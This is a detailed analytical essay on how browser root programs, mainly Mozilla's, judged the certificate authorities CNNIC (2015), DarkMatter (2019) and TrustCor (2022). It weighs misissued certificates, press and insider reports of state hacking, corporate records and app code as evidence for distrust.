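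Threatpost's *Apple Leaves CNNIC Root in iOS, OSX Certificate Trust Lists* called the two penalties unusually severe. In its *Declaration* (2015), CNNIC called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible" and promised its customers that their rights would not suffer. Many Chinese readers commented approvingly under Mozilla's announcement. But one reader, who had used Firefox since 2006, said they had just uninstalled it and asked why Mozilla still trusted American CAs after the exposure of PRISM, a US surveillance programme.

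Microsoft did much less. Microsoft's *Improperly Issued Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing* (2015) announced that Windows would stop trusting MCS's intermediate, but Microsoft continued to trust CNNIC's roots. Apple made no public statement until 30 June, when Apple (2015) said in the notes to an iPhone update that it would trust only a subset of the certificates CNNIC had issued before the incident. CIO's *Apple releases tons of security updates for recent flaws and exploits* suggested that Apple and Microsoft had been reluctant to act because of their business in China, but its only evidence was that they did business there.

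GreatFire, a group that campaigns against Chinese internet censorship, did not notice Apple's change until September. By then, according to its *Apple blocked CNNIC CA months after MITM attacks* (2015), Microsoft was the only major browser maker that still fully trusted CNNIC. The other three trusted CNNIC's roots only for old certificates, all of which would eventually expire.

### GreatFire's claim of state complicity

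GreatFire had been asking software companies to drop CNNIC since 2013. In March 2015, its *Evidence shows CNNIC and CAC behind MITM attacks* called Google's post "concrete proof" that CNNIC, and by extension the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state body above it, was complicit in man-in-the-middle attacks. GreatFire was right that the two were connected. Mozilla also described CNNIC as administered by the CAC, so the protesters of 2010 had good reason to doubt Liu Yan's statement.

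The evidence that CNNIC was complicit is much weaker. GreatFire quoted Langley's post on the false certificates but omitted that it called CNNIC's explanation "congruent with the facts" and reported no indication of abuse. GreatFire connected the incident to attacks in October 2014 on users of Google, Yahoo, Apple's iCloud and Microsoft's Outlook. It had traced those attacks to China's internet backbone, and it inferred that CNNIC had taken part in them, or had at least allowed them, because CNNIC helps to run the national network. GreatFire did not produce a CNNIC-signed certificate from any of the attacks.

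By MCS's account, the 2015 firewall was in its own lab and intercepted one computer's traffic. To use the firewall's key against people in China, someone would have had to copy the key or route those people's traffic through Egypt, and GreatFire had no evidence of either. It would also have been a strange way to spy, because the intermediate certificate expired after about two weeks and could be traced directly to CNNIC, and the firewall used it on Google's sites, where Chrome was most likely to catch it.

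Daniel Micay replied to this kind of argument in the mailing-list discussion, saying that the Chinese military would obviously hide behind a distant company and that anyone can fake logs within a few days. The innocent explanation did come mostly from interested parties. Markham acknowledged that most of the evidence was from CNNIC, or from MCS by way of CNNIC, which he said was often the case in such incidents. MCS's managing director offered his firewall logs for inspection but warned that they might be gone after two days. Google concluded, as CNNIC did, that nobody had used the certificates outside MCS's test network, but Langley's post does not explain how Google established this.

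Negligence is still the better explanation. Micay's theory would fit almost any evidence, since anyone who holds it can explain an innocent-looking incident as good cover. This incident therefore gives the theory little support, although someone who already distrusted CNNIC for other reasons would not have to change their mind.

GreatFire also accused CNNIC of suppressing the news. According to *CNNIC censored Google and Mozilla's posts about CNNIC CA*, officials phoned the blogger William Long and demanded that he delete his Chinese translation of Google's post. Long wrote in his message that the call came from a provincial government's press office, not from CNNIC. Either way, officials might have wanted to hide an embarrassing accident just as much as a failed spying operation.

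### Breach without motive

Mozilla could punish CNNIC without settling any of this. In its analysis, it called it an "egregious" practice for a CA to issue an unconstrained intermediate to an outsider it has not vetted, whatever the CA's reasons. Palmer thought an accidental misissuance was in some ways worse than a deliberate one, because an accident means that the CA's controls did not work, while someone acting deliberately has to get around them. Langley said that CNNIC had delegated its authority to an organization unfit to hold it. If a company could get an unconstrained intermediate from CNNIC by asking for one to use in a test, so could a front company for any intelligence service, including one hostile to China. CNNIC's users were therefore at risk even if CNNIC was completely loyal to them.

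The 2015 certificates were for Google's sites and led back to CNNIC's root, which was almost exactly what Nightingale had asked for in 2010. They were good evidence that CNNIC was careless, but little evidence either way about the spying that the protesters had feared. Browser makers that always waited for a false certificate would tend to catch careless CAs and miss disloyal ones, which could avoid sites with pinned keys.

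## Press investigations and insider testimony: DarkMatter, 2019

In July 2019, Mozilla rejected an application from DarkMatter, a security company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), to become a trusted certificate authority. Nobody had caught DarkMatter issuing a false certificate. The case against it rested on press reports that it had hacked phones for the UAE government. Mozilla had to decide whether a company's conduct in one business was reason enough to keep it out of another.

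### Four roots and six intermediates

DarkMatter applied to Mozilla on 28 December 2017, according to *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal* (Rescorla, 2020). It wanted Firefox to trust four root certificates. Two were in its own name, and the other two, called UAE Global Root, belonged to the UAE's national certificate system.

DarkMatter could already issue certificates that Firefox accepted. QuoVadis, a CA that DigiCert later bought, had signed intermediates for DarkMatter and ran them until November 2017, when it handed control to DarkMatter. The early intermediates were meant to limit DarkMatter to the UAE's .ae domain, but many organisations there used .com or .org addresses, so unconstrained intermediates replaced them in 2017. These allowed DarkMatter to issue a certificate for any website, as MCS could in 2015. Unlike MCS, DarkMatter had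 its own practice statement and annual audits.

Refusing the roots would therefore have changed little by itself. On 22 February 2019, Wayne Thayer, who managed Mozilla's root program, opened a public discussion titled *DarkMatter Concerns* (Thayer, 2019). He asked whether Mozilla should block the intermediates and, in turn, refuse the roots. He wrote that Mozilla knew of no direct evidence of misused certificates, but that the press reports strongly suggested "misuse is likely to occur, if it has not already".

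### What the reporters' sources said

The Intercept published the first major investigation in October 2016. In the passage Rescorla quotes, unnamed sources familiar with DarkMatter's activities said it was looking for flaws in hardware and software so that it could install malware. They said it could take over a nearby phone or surveillance camera and spy through it, alter its messages or block its signal. A few months earlier, the security researcher Simone Margaritelli had written on his blog that UAE intelligence had tried to hire him to spy on the country's people.

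Reuters had better sources for its January 2019 report. One was Lori Stroud, whom a Maryland contractor had recruited to help the UAE with hacking operations, which she did for three years. In 2016, according to Reuters, the UAE moved the operation, called Project Raven, from the contractor to DarkMatter. Stroud and other Americans who had worked on it said it then began to target Americans.

Reuters had also seen internal documents showing that by June 2017 Raven had hacked the phone of Ahmed Mansoor's wife. A secret court sentenced Mansoor, a critic of the government, to ten years in prison that year. The operatives code-named his wife Purple Egret and used a tool called Karma, which could break into iPhones around the world.

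Stroud could describe work she had done herself, and her account did not flatter her. Reuters could check it against the documents. The Intercept's anonymous sources were harder for outsiders to assess. But the passages that Mozilla's committee later relied on were about hacking phones and other devices, and did not mention certificates.

### DarkMatter's denials

Scott Rea, who headed DarkMatter's certificate business, answered Thayer within a day. He wrote that the company's work was solely defensive and that it had never carried out "non-defensive cyber activities against any nationality". The chief executive, Karim Sabbagh, then called the reporting misleading in a letter. Jonathan Rudenberg, a participant in the discussion, pointed out that "defensive cyber activities" has no standard definition and that Sabbagh did not directly deny any of the reports in the letter. Hanno Böck, a security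 journalist, thought that either the Reuters story or Sabbagh's statement had to be false.

Benjamin Gabriel, DarkMatter's general counsel, said that the articles by Reuters and The Intercept described people and events from before DarkMatter existed, and that their sources were anonymous or had a hidden agenda. The claim about timing could be true of Stroud's early work for the contractor, but not of the break-in that Reuters dated to June 2017.

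Gabriel's reply to Margaritelli was more specific. He said DarkMatter had never offered Margaritelli a job, had never employed the people who supposedly interviewed him, and had no office where the interview supposedly took place. Thayer had cited the blog post in February, but it was not among the four articles he relied on in July.

### The missing random bit

Seven minutes after Thayer opened the discussion, an engineer named Corey Bonnell reported a technical fault in DarkMatter's certificates. Under the Baseline Requirements, every certificate's serial number must contain at least 64 bits from a secure random number generator. The randomness protects against an attacker who requests a harmless certificate designed so that the CA's signature on it will also be valid for a forged one. The attacker would have to predict the serial number to prepare the pair.

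Bonnell looked at 23 DarkMatter certificates and found that each had a 64-bit serial number beginning with a 0. If all 64 bits had been random, the chance of every number beginning with a 0 would have been 1 in 2^23, or about 1 in 8.4 million. Two days later, he reported the same pattern in all 235 certificates that DarkMatter had logged since the rule took effect in September 2016, for which the chance would have been 1 in 2^235.

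The cause was EJBCA, a popular program for running CAs. Serial numbers have to be positive, and in the format that certificates use, a 64-bit number whose first bit is 1 is negative. EJBCA generated 64 random bits and tried again if the result was negative. The first bit was therefore always 0, which left only 63 random bits and half as many possible serial numbers as the rule intended.

Rea first argued that DarkMatter had obeyed the rule as written, because each serial number contained 64 bits of the generator's output. Matthew Hardeman, a software developer who often took DarkMatter's side, thought this was right "pedantically speaking". Ryan Sleevi, the Google engineer who had listed CNNIC's breaches in 2015, then showed from old discussions how CAs had understood the rule when they adopted it. DarkMatter backed down, stopped issuing certificates until it had fixed the fault, and replaced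 the affected ones.

Much larger CAs had made the same mistake. Hurst (2019), in *Google Trust Services*, reported that Google had issued 100,836 such certificates and discovered this by following the discussion about DarkMatter. Google's internal audits had missed the fault because they examined certificates one at a time, and the pattern was visible only across many. Apple found more than 878,000 faulty certificates, according to MacSurfer's *Apple, Google, GoDaddy misissued TLS certificates with weak serial numbers*. The Register (2019) reported that GoDaddy first estimated 1.8 million, then lowered the figure to 285,936.

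Neither Hurst nor the makers of EJBCA considered the missing bit a material security risk. Google and Apple had the same fault, so it was no sign of disloyalty on DarkMatter's part. Sleevi was more troubled by how the company had handled it. He thought a competent CA would have worked out the problem without needing others to explain it. He also noted that DarkMatter had still not supplied a report on two earlier faulty certificates, nine months after Mozilla had asked for one. Thayer left all these technical matters out of his decision.

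### Judging a CA by its conduct

DarkMatter had a good record by the usual measures. It had passed two WebTrust audits, in October 2017 and October 2018. It said it had published all its website certificates in CT logs before anyone required this. Bonnell and others inspected them and found technical faults but no false certificate. One participant complained that Mozilla was looking into a crystal ball. A CA accused of issuing a false certificate can dispute the evidence or explain the mistake, but it can't prove that it won't issue one in the future.

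Hardeman worried that a refusal at Mozilla's discretion would invite charges of favouritism. He could not remember another CA that Mozilla had refused mainly on subjective grounds. He also warned against trusting the press too readily, citing Bloomberg's disputed story about Supermicro hardware. DigiCert took a similar position. It would revoke DarkMatter's intermediates if a browser maker formally asked, or if it saw direct evidence of serious wrongdoing, but not because of allegations.

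Hardeman argued that a government that wanted to misuse a CA could quietly buy a small, struggling one and hide its ownership behind trusts and shell companies, whereas DarkMatter had applied under its own name. If Mozilla refused applicants like DarkMatter, the next one might hide its ownership instead. He also thought that Mozilla could supervise DarkMatter better as a root CA, answering directly to Mozilla, than as the holder of intermediate certificates under another company.

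Gabriel also argued for DarkMatter that people in the UAE had no local CA to serve them. Alex Gaynor, a Mozilla employee writing in a personal capacity, said the United States differed from the UAE because its intelligence services answer to the law and to elected politicians. Nick Lamb replied that American officials had tortured people without going to prison for it, and that users needed protection from both governments. His point is serious for Mozilla because American CAs make up much of its root store. If Mozilla had refused DarkMatter only because the UAE is an autocracy, it would have been judging the country rather than the company.

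### Judging a CA by its risk

The argument for refusal starts from the difference between the two possible mistakes. If Mozilla wrongly refused DarkMatter, the company would lose business and its customers would have to get their certificates elsewhere. If Mozilla wrongly admitted it, DarkMatter could help to intercept the traffic of any Firefox user. Suppose that a wrong admission is h times as costly as a wrong refusal, and that p is the chance that the CA will be misused. Refusal is then the better choice when p × h is greater than 1 − p, which is the same as

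p > 1 / (1 + h).

If h is 100, Mozilla should refuse any applicant whose risk is above about 1%. The reports did not have to be certain for DarkMatter to exceed this. Suppose there was an 80% chance that they were true, and a 10% chance that a company which did such things would also misuse its CA. The risk would be 8%. (All these figures are invented.)

The same calculation also explains why DarkMatter's defenders were uneasy. With a threshold of 1%, even a report with a 15% chance of being true would justify excluding a CA, and a rival or a hostile government might be able to plant such a report. A root program that reasons this way needs to closely examine how reporters know what they claim.

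DarkMatter's audits and logs did little to lower the risk. EFF (2019), the digital rights group, expected DarkMatter to meet the technical standards eventually, but objected that the standards ignored a company's conflicts of interest and its history of trying to break encryption. It compared admitting DarkMatter to letting a fox guard the henhouse. Sleevi gave no weight to DarkMatter's promise to log its certificates. Firefox did not check for proof of logging until 2025, so in 2019 it would have accepted a false certificate that DarkMatter had kept out of the logs. The 235 certificates Bonnell examined were only the ones DarkMatter had chosen to show.

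Hardeman thought the owner's self-interest was better protection than any corporate paperwork, since a CA that nobody trusts is worth nothing. But DarkMatter's CA had logged only 235 certificates in more than two years, and its owner had other business with the UAE government that was probably worth far more than the CA.

The same reports also give a reason to think DarkMatter would have had less use for false certificates. A tool like Karma takes messages straight from the phone, which reduces the need to intercept them in transit. But such tools stop working when the manufacturer fixes the flaw they depend on, and a trusted CA would have been a useful alternative.

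Gaynor based his argument on honesty. Root programs depend heavily on what CAs tell them about their own systems and mistakes, and he could see no explanation for some of DarkMatter's statements "besides lying". If he was right, DarkMatter was unfit to run a CA even if it would never have issued a false certificate. But to accept his argument, Mozilla had to believe the reporters over the company.

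### The refusal

Thayer announced his decision on 9 July 2019. He recommended that Mozilla block all six intermediates, refuse the four roots and refuse any new request from DigitalTrust, as DarkMatter's certificate business was now called. He also warned that Mozilla would treat an attempt to get around the decision, such as by buying another CA, as a violation of it.

Thayer thought the allegations were credible because four independent and well-sourced articles had appeared in reputable publications years apart. This somewhat overstates their independence, since two of the four were from The Intercept and three came out within five months in 2019. But DigitalTrust was wrong to describe them all as repeating a single claim from 2016, because Reuters had its own witnesses and documents.

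Thayer admitted that both sides had solid arguments and said the decision was partly subjective, like every earlier decision to distrust a CA. He added that Mozilla would have to reject most applicants if it applied its existing criteria rigidly. He did not weigh the benefits of admitting DarkMatter, because Mozilla had changed its policy in 2018 to consider only the risks to users.

Kathleen Wilson, who shared responsibility for the root program, agreed a week later. She liked another participant's comparison of Mozilla to the guarantor of a large loan, who should be very sure of the borrower. She wrote that if she had thought of herself as CNNIC's guarantor, the public's concerns would have been enough to make her doubt CNNIC, and Mozilla might have avoided the trouble of 2015.

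CNNIC is a weaker precedent than Wilson suggested, because its failure in 2015 was most likely due to carelessness and not the spying that protesters had feared. Wilson had mentioned a counterexample earlier in the discussion. Mozilla had kept the Swedish telecoms company TeliaSonera in its root store despite accusations that it helped governments to spy, and by 2019 she knew of no evidence that it had knowingly issued a false certificate. The comparison with a guarantor doesn't depend on either case. It means that an applicant has to earn Mozilla's confidence, and that Mozilla can withhold it without proving anything.

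DigitalTrust complained that it had first heard of the decision from Reuters. It said the reasoning was circular, because press reports had shaped Mozilla's opinion and the press now treated that opinion as confirmation of the reports. It demanded that Mozilla either reverse the decision or write down its new standard and apply it to every CA that works closely with a government.

### The appeal

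On 16 July, Digital Trust's *Appeal to Mozilla Foundation Board of Directors* (2019) disputed the decision on six grounds. Mozilla passed it to the committee of Firefox's technical leadership, and Eric Rescorla replied on the committee's behalf on 24 February 2020. The committee would overrule Thayer only if he had been clearly wrong or the process had been seriously flawed. By that standard, it found that Thayer could reasonably consider the allegations credible and see a risk to users if they were true. It did not decide for itself whether DarkMatter had hacked anyone.

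Digital Trust's appeal first alleged conflicts of interest. It pointed out that Google and Microsoft, two of the four companies that control the main root stores, also run large search engines, and said that they had a financial interest in the certificate market. Search engines supplied 93% to 94% of the Mozilla Corporation's revenue, and the Corporation employed Thayer. Rescorla found the link tenuous, because there were already many CAs, including the free Let's Encrypt, and Google would gain little by keeping out one more. He also said that participants in the discussion had only given advice and did not have to disclose their interests, though many had listed their employers publicly. His first point is convincing, but the second is less so, because biased advice can mislead the person who decides.

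The second ground was unfair procedure. DigitalTrust objected that Thayer's opening message linked DarkMatter to something it had not done by mentioning CAs caught intercepting traffic. Rescorla answered that Thayer had said in the same paragraph that there was no direct evidence of misuse. He added that the discussion was meant to inform Thayer, who was not acting as an impartial judge between two sides. DigitalTrust had some reason to complain, however, because Mozilla had shown which way it was leaning, even though the process was public. Thayer's opening message already stated the case for distrust, and Gabriel had quoted a senior Mozilla engineer telling the press that future misuse was likely.

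DigitalTrust's third ground was that Thayer had abused his discretion by ignoring important facts and exaggerating the risks. Rescorla considered that he had already answered this in discussing the allegations and the risk, and found that Thayer had stayed within his discretion.

The fourth ground was discrimination. DigitalTrust argued that Thayer had given no weight to its audits and had questioned the UAE's right to run its own CAs. Rescorla replied that the audits were "a floor, not a ceiling" and that Mozilla's policy exists to benefit users, not states that want their own roots. He added that he would have been concerned if people in the UAE could not get certificates, but that they apparently could.

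Rescorla also repeated an offer that Thayer had made in July. DigitalTrust could become a "managed" subordinate CA: an established CA would hold the private keys and check who controls each domain, while DigitalTrust dealt with the customers. The American company cPanel had such an arrangement with the CA Sectigo. A managed CA would have met the practical need for a local supplier. But DigitalTrust had already complained that newcomers would pay a premium "without the added benefit of control", and Mozilla did not want to give it that control.

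The fifth ground concerned ownership. Thayer had doubted that DarkMatter and DigitalTrust could act independently, because Faisal Al Bannai, DarkMatter's founder, controlled both. DigitalTrust replied that they were sister companies under one parent, that the law treats a company as separate from its shareholders, and that other CAs had complicated ownership too. Rescorla thought this confused a legal standard with Mozilla's practical one, which was whether misconduct by one sister company reflected on the other.

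Rescorla's answer is stronger, because legal separation does not stop a common owner from giving both companies instructions. Rea had also told Thayer in February that the CA was run by one of DarkMatter's business units and relied on other units to protect its systems, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had always been independent.

The committee declined to consider the sixth ground, a claim that Mozilla had broken antitrust law, and dismissed the appeal.

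### What came out later

In September 2021, three former DarkMatter managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, settled a criminal case with the US Department of Justice by signing a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors agree not to pursue charges as long as the accused keep to its terms. According to *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Immergut, 2025), they agreed that they had knowingly conspired to break the main American law against hacking, both at DarkMatter and at CyberPoint, the Maryland contractor that ran Project Raven before it. They also admitted breaking the rules on selling sensitive military technology, according to CJA's *U.S. Export of Cybersurveillance to Repressive Regimes*.

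The agreement did not cover DarkMatter itself, and people sometimes settle to avoid a trial. But it is much better evidence than an anonymous source, because the three men accepted a written statement of facts about their own work. It bears out the central claim in the Reuters report and makes Rea's assurance that DarkMatter had done only defensive work very hard to believe.

According to testimony from a later lawsuit, the three men were formally on loan to a UAE government group called Cyber Intelligence Operations while they worked on Project Raven. They kept their DarkMatter email addresses and benefits, and stayed in the same building as their DarkMatter colleagues. DarkMatter could therefore argue that the government had done the hacking and that the company's denials were true in a narrow sense. But the arrangement offers a root program little reassurance, because it means DarkMatter's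 managers could work for an intelligence service without leaving the company.

Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi campaigner for women's rights, brought the lawsuit. She alleges that DarkMatter and the three men hacked her iPhone and took data from it while she was in the United States, from 28 November to 2 December 2017. That was around the time QuoVadis gave DarkMatter control of its intermediates, and less than four weeks before DarkMatter applied to Mozilla. In March 2018, she says, UAE officers arrested her and sent her to Saudi Arabia, where interrogators who tortured her mentioned details of her private messages.

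Alhathloul sued in Oregon in December 2021. Judge Karin Immergut dismissed her first complaint because the court had no jurisdiction over the defendants, but let her file a new one. In August 2025, after an appeals court expanded American courts' jurisdiction in internet cases, Immergut allowed the hacking claims to go ahead. She dismissed a claim that the three men had committed a crime against humanity. At this stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling does not confirm them.

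The defendants then asked for permission to appeal early, which Alhathloul opposed. DarkMatter Group (2025) filed its formal answer to her complaint on 1 October. No ruling on the facts was known by December 2026. Even a judgment in her favour would not show what DarkMatter would have done with a root certificate, because the hacking she describes exploited flaws in Apple's iMessage and needed no false certificate.

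## Corporate records and app code: TrustCor, 2022

Joel Reardon, a professor in Calgary, and Serge Egelman, a researcher at Berkeley, built the case against TrustCor. Both study what phone apps do with their users' data, and they came across TrustCor while investigating something else. Their evidence came from company registers, domain records and app code, most of which anyone could look up. It did not include a false certificate or an insider's account.

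TrustCor was a small CA with three roots in Mozilla's store. It also owned MsgSafe, an email service it advertised as private. Reardon (2022) presented the findings in *concerns about Trustcor*, posted to Mozilla's mailing list on 8 November 2022, the same day the Washington Post reported them. He and Egelman had alerted Google, Mozilla and Apple in April and said they had heard little back.

### The kit and its maker

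The investigation began with a software development kit, ready-made code that developers build into their apps. *The Curious Case of Coulus Coelib*, published by AppCensus, an app-analysis company in which both researchers are involved, describes how they noticed it. An app called WiFi Mouse was sending the hardware address of the user's router to a server at measurelib.com. A router's address can reveal where a phone is, so Android requires apps to have location permission to read it. WiFi Mouse lacked that permission and got the address another way. Other apps with the same kit sent the user's phone number, email address, exact location or copied text.

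The apps' privacy policies did not mention measurelib.com, and a search of their code for the name found nothing. The researchers then looked for code that all the apps shared, and found one rare library. Its text was encrypted, but the apps had to decrypt it to run, so they also contained the key. The decrypted text included the server's address. A developers' forum led the researchers to a web page explaining how to install the library. The page belonged to Measurement Systems, a company registered in Panama that paid developers to include the library in their apps.

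AppCensus reported eleven apps to Google in October 2021, including several for Muslim prayer and Quran recitation. Google removed these apps and others containing the kit from its app store.

The evidence for this link is very strong because anyone with the apps could repeat the test. The test shows that Measurement Systems collected people's data without telling them, but not who received it. Many companies collect such data to sell to advertisers.

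### Measurement Systems and Packet Forensics

An older domain record showed that Vostrom Holdings, a Virginia company, had registered Measurement Systems' website. Vostrom had filed papers in 2007 to do business as Packet Forensics, according to Stars and Stripes (2022), which reprinted the Washington Post's story. Packet Forensics, the Arizona company whose 2010 brochure offered governments an interception device, had sold interception services to American agencies for more than a decade.

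The domain record alone would be weak evidence, because a company may register a domain for a client. But a Raymond Alan Saulino had registered Measurement Systems as a business in Virginia, and a Raymond A. Saulino with the same home address was an officer of Packet Forensics International. The spokesman who talked to Wired about the device in 2010 was also named Ray Saulino.

Packet Forensics' lawyer said that a company once associated with it had been a customer of Measurement Systems, but that there was no ownership stake. That may be true, but customers don't usually register their supplier's website and business, so the records make a close working relationship very likely. They don't prove that Packet Forensics owned Measurement Systems or received its data.

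### The domain trustcor.co

Vostrom had registered dozens of other domains, including trustcor.co, which sent visitors to TrustCor's own website. Reardon acknowledged that Vostrom might have done this as a favour. He also found that Vostrom held decoymail.com in 2014 and TrustCor held it in 2015. DecoyMail was an email service created by Rodney Joffe, who had filed Packet Forensics' original registration and was listed as one of the company's managers in 2021.

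TrustCor gave two explanations for trustcor.co. In *False Claims and Media* (2022), Rachel McPherson, its vice-president of operations, described a "lookalike" domain as part of a possible attack on the company and said TrustCor had used its trademarks to force the owner to sell. Ten days later she wrote that TrustCor had bought the DecoyMail system and turned it into MsgSafe. She said that for some years the software had kept registering new domains, including trustcor.co, through an account belonging to one of DecoyMail's original shareholders.

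The two explanations are compatible if the shareholder had refused to hand the domain over, but then there was no attack. The second explanation is plausible and accounts for both domains, so they should not count as two separate coincidences. It also means TrustCor had bought its email product from people connected with Packet Forensics. But a purchase doesn't make the buyer loyal to the seller, and the domains don't explain what Reardon found in Panama.

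### The Panamanian filings

TrustCor and Measurement Systems registered in Panama a month apart, with identical lists of officers. As far as Reardon could tell, those officers appeared in the records of only three companies. Names supplied by a law firm or agent, the innocent explanation McPherson first suggested, would normally appear in the records of many.

Two names on the list, Frigate Bay Holding and Chivalric Holding Company, belonged to companies. In September 2020, somebody had set up a Frigate Bay Holdings in Wyoming and a Chivalric Holding Company in New Mexico. Saulino signed papers as manager of the Wyoming company in 2022. Reardon mixed up his references to the Panamanian and Wyoming companies in his first message, and corrected them after McPherson objected that the names were different.

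McPherson said that TrustCor had never had American owners and that the American companies were impostors, created to extract information about TrustCor from insurers. She suspected an American defence contractor. She gave no documents to support this. Another problem with her theory is that the two Panamanian holding companies behind TrustCor were also behind Measurement Systems, which Saulino himself had registered in Virginia. If he was impersonating them, he was impersonating that company's backers. The simpler explanation is that he worked with them, though the similar names do not prove it.

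TrustCor's position on the officers changed. On 8 November, McPherson was certain that the two companies shared no officers. On 18 November, she wrote that they had shared a group of investors, which TrustCor's staff had only recently learned. She said that the investors' joint holding had been dissolved in mid-2021, that TrustCor now belonged to its employees, and that she was the largest shareholder. She said the Panamanian register was out of date because of slow legal work and the illness and death of a founder, Ian Abramowitz. On 26 November, she added that Abramowitz had signed for both holding companies in 2013.

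The shared officers were the most important link. TrustCor eventually confirmed that the overlap had existed in the past, and only its end date remained in dispute.

### The readable copy in MsgSafe

Measurement Systems had scrambled the code of its software development kit in every app Egelman had examined except one, a test version of MsgSafe's Android app from late 2017. The names and text in that copy of the kit were readable. Egelman asked how MsgSafe had obtained an unscrambled copy.

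On 20 November, he reported that the copy also contained a certificate for a MsgSafe server, an1.msgsafe.io, and an instruction to send the collected data there. In the other apps, the same part of the code sent the data to measurelib.com, so somebody had adapted the kit for MsgSafe before it went into the app.

McPherson wrote that TrustCor's records showed a contractor had added the kit. She said he had acted without permission and in breach of his contract, and had also set up the server. TrustCor recovered an old copy of the server from a backup and found a program that could forward incoming traffic to another address, but did not find that address. According to McPherson, the app had never got beyond testing, fewer than one in a thousand MsgSafe users could have installed it, and TrustCor had abandoned it more than three years earlier. She added that the contractor had never had access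 to the CA's systems.

Measurement Systems paid developers to include its kit, so the contractor had a possible motive. An early test version might also have been left unscrambled because it was early. But if the contractor acted on his own, he happened to choose, from all the kits on the market, one made by a company with the same officers as his client, and then obtained a version adapted to his client's server. Someone connected with both companies could have introduced him to Measurement Systems, but in that case he was not acting entirely on his own.

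Even on the worst interpretation, the app is evidence about MsgSafe, not about TrustCor's certificates. MsgSafe used them for encrypted email, but the kit did not need them to collect data.

### MsgSafe's promises and TrustCor's addresses

MsgSafe advertised end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient can read a message, and stated on its home page that it could not read its users' email. Reardon recorded what his browser sent to MsgSafe and found that it included the text of his messages. The connection was encrypted, but the company could read whatever arrived. Egelman got the same result. Jon Callas, a cryptographer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, tested the service for the Washington Post and found that MsgSafe had created his private key and kept it.

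In a simpler test, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda opened a MsgSafe account, sent it a message, and then reset the password through another email address, as if he had forgotten it. He could still read the message in a fresh browser window. He had supplied no secret that could have decrypted it, so MsgSafe must have been able to decrypt it without him.

McPherson replied that many web-based services keep keys on their servers, and that customers could upload their own public key and have their mail forwarded encrypted. Even then, as Valsorda understood it, MsgSafe would receive the message unencrypted before forwarding it. The claim on the home page was false for an ordinary account. That is bad for a company whose business is trust, but it is weak evidence of spying. Egelman himself pointed out that American regulators had pursued the video-call company Zoom over a similar claim.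 Reardon was willing to attribute it to incompetence, though he thought a CA ought to get its encryption right.

TrustCor gave conflicting accounts of where it operated. Its website promoted the "geo-jurisdiction advantage" of a Panamanian company with technical operations in Curaçao, a Caribbean island with strict privacy laws. Its audit reports placed the CA in Toronto, and its practice statement placed the data centres in Phoenix, Arizona. Apple's root program noted that the Toronto address seemed to be a UPS store and that, according to Ontario's records, TrustCor had ceased activity there at the end of 2016.

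McPherson answered that the Curaçao passage referred to MsgSafe and that the CA's equipment was in Arizona. A few employees still worked from home in Canada, where the company also kept a secure storage facility. This is a reasonable account of a small company with scattered staff, and TrustCor had disclosed the Phoenix location in its practice statement. But a customer reading the website would have thought the whole company was beyond the reach of American courts, although those courts could reach the CA's signing equipment.

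### No false certificate

Reardon wrote that he had found no evidence of TrustCor issuing a bad certificate. Google separately studied TrustCor's website certificates and also found no sign of misissuance. Most of the certificates were for domains belonging to No-IP, a service that gives a fixed name to home devices whose network addresses keep changing. Only about 35% of the names in the certificates led to a reachable site, and only 59% of those sites were using a TrustCor certificate. McPherson explained that home devices are often offline.

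Reardon's search of the public CT logs could have missed some certificates. He knew of no comparable logs for certificates used to protect email or sign software, both of which TrustCor could issue, and Firefox still accepted unlogged website certificates in 2022.

The only evidence of actual interception came from an anonymous source in the Washington Post's story, whom the paper described as familiar with Packet Forensics' work. The source said the company had used TrustCor's certificate process and MsgSafe to help the US government catch suspected terrorists, and agreed with the researchers' guess that it did this only against valuable targets and for short periods. Packet Forensics' lawyer said the company had no business relationship with TrustCor but would not say whether it had one previously. McPherson denied that TrustCor had ever helped any government or company monitor its customers.

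If the source was right, this was the sort of CA misuse that Soghoian and Stamm had warned of in 2010. But the paper published no documents supporting the claim, and someone with no traces of misuse to point to would also describe it as brief and selective. The story deserves less weight than Reuters' account of Project Raven, which had a named witness and internal records. Mozilla did not mention the claim among its reasons.

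### Mozilla's questions

Kathleen Wilson replied for Mozilla about two hours after Reardon's message. Mozilla (2022) asked TrustCor to explain, by 22 November:

- how the readable copy of the kit had got into MsgSafe
- who owned and ran TrustCor, and how it was related to Measurement Systems and Packet Forensics, now and in the past
- whether it could produce registration papers showing that the CA was a different company from the one with the shared officers
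- how many email certificates had had their private keys stored in the affected app
- what its roots were worth to Mozilla's users compared with the risk
- what qualifications its auditor had.

Wilson also explained how Mozilla would respond to TrustCor's answers. If Mozilla needed more time after 22 November, it would set a distrust-after date of 29 November and keep investigating. If TrustCor showed that the accusations had no merit, and nobody found misused certificates, its roots would stay in Mozilla's root store. If the concerns were justified but there was no reason to suspect misuse, Mozilla would reject new certificates and remove the roots once existing certificates had expired. If TrustCor had misused certificates, or backdated them to get around the cut-off, Mozilla would remove the roots sooner.

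Under this plan, Mozilla could remove TrustCor even if no one found a false certificate. Finding one would affect only how quickly Mozilla did so. In 2010, Johnathan Nightingale had wanted CNNIC's accusers to produce a false certificate. TrustCor's accusers had produced company records, and Mozilla expected TrustCor to answer them.

### TrustCor's defence

McPherson also defended TrustCor more generally, saying that the CA and MsgSafe were separate businesses with separate equipment and networks. She said a 2013 "exclusion agreement" kept shareholders from having any control over the CA, so it did not matter who they were, "even if it's the devil". She added that no root program required a CA to trace its shareholders' shareholders, and argued that if a common investor were enough to connect two companies, most CAs would be suspect. Some CAs belonged to governments or defence companies, she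 said, and nobody was questioning them.

Her point about investors is fair in general. Matthew Hardeman, who had often sided with DarkMatter in 2019, also observed that the fund managers BlackRock and Vanguard probably own parts of several CAs along with less reputable businesses. But a fund with small stakes in thousands of companies is quite different from two holding companies that appear together behind two small firms registered a month apart.

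The exclusion agreement is less convincing. TrustCor did not publish it in the discussion, although participants asked for it. An agreement to keep the owners away from the CA would also have done little to restrain Abramowitz, who had been TrustCor's chief financial officer and had signed for its owners. When McPherson called the investors passive, she made an exception for him.

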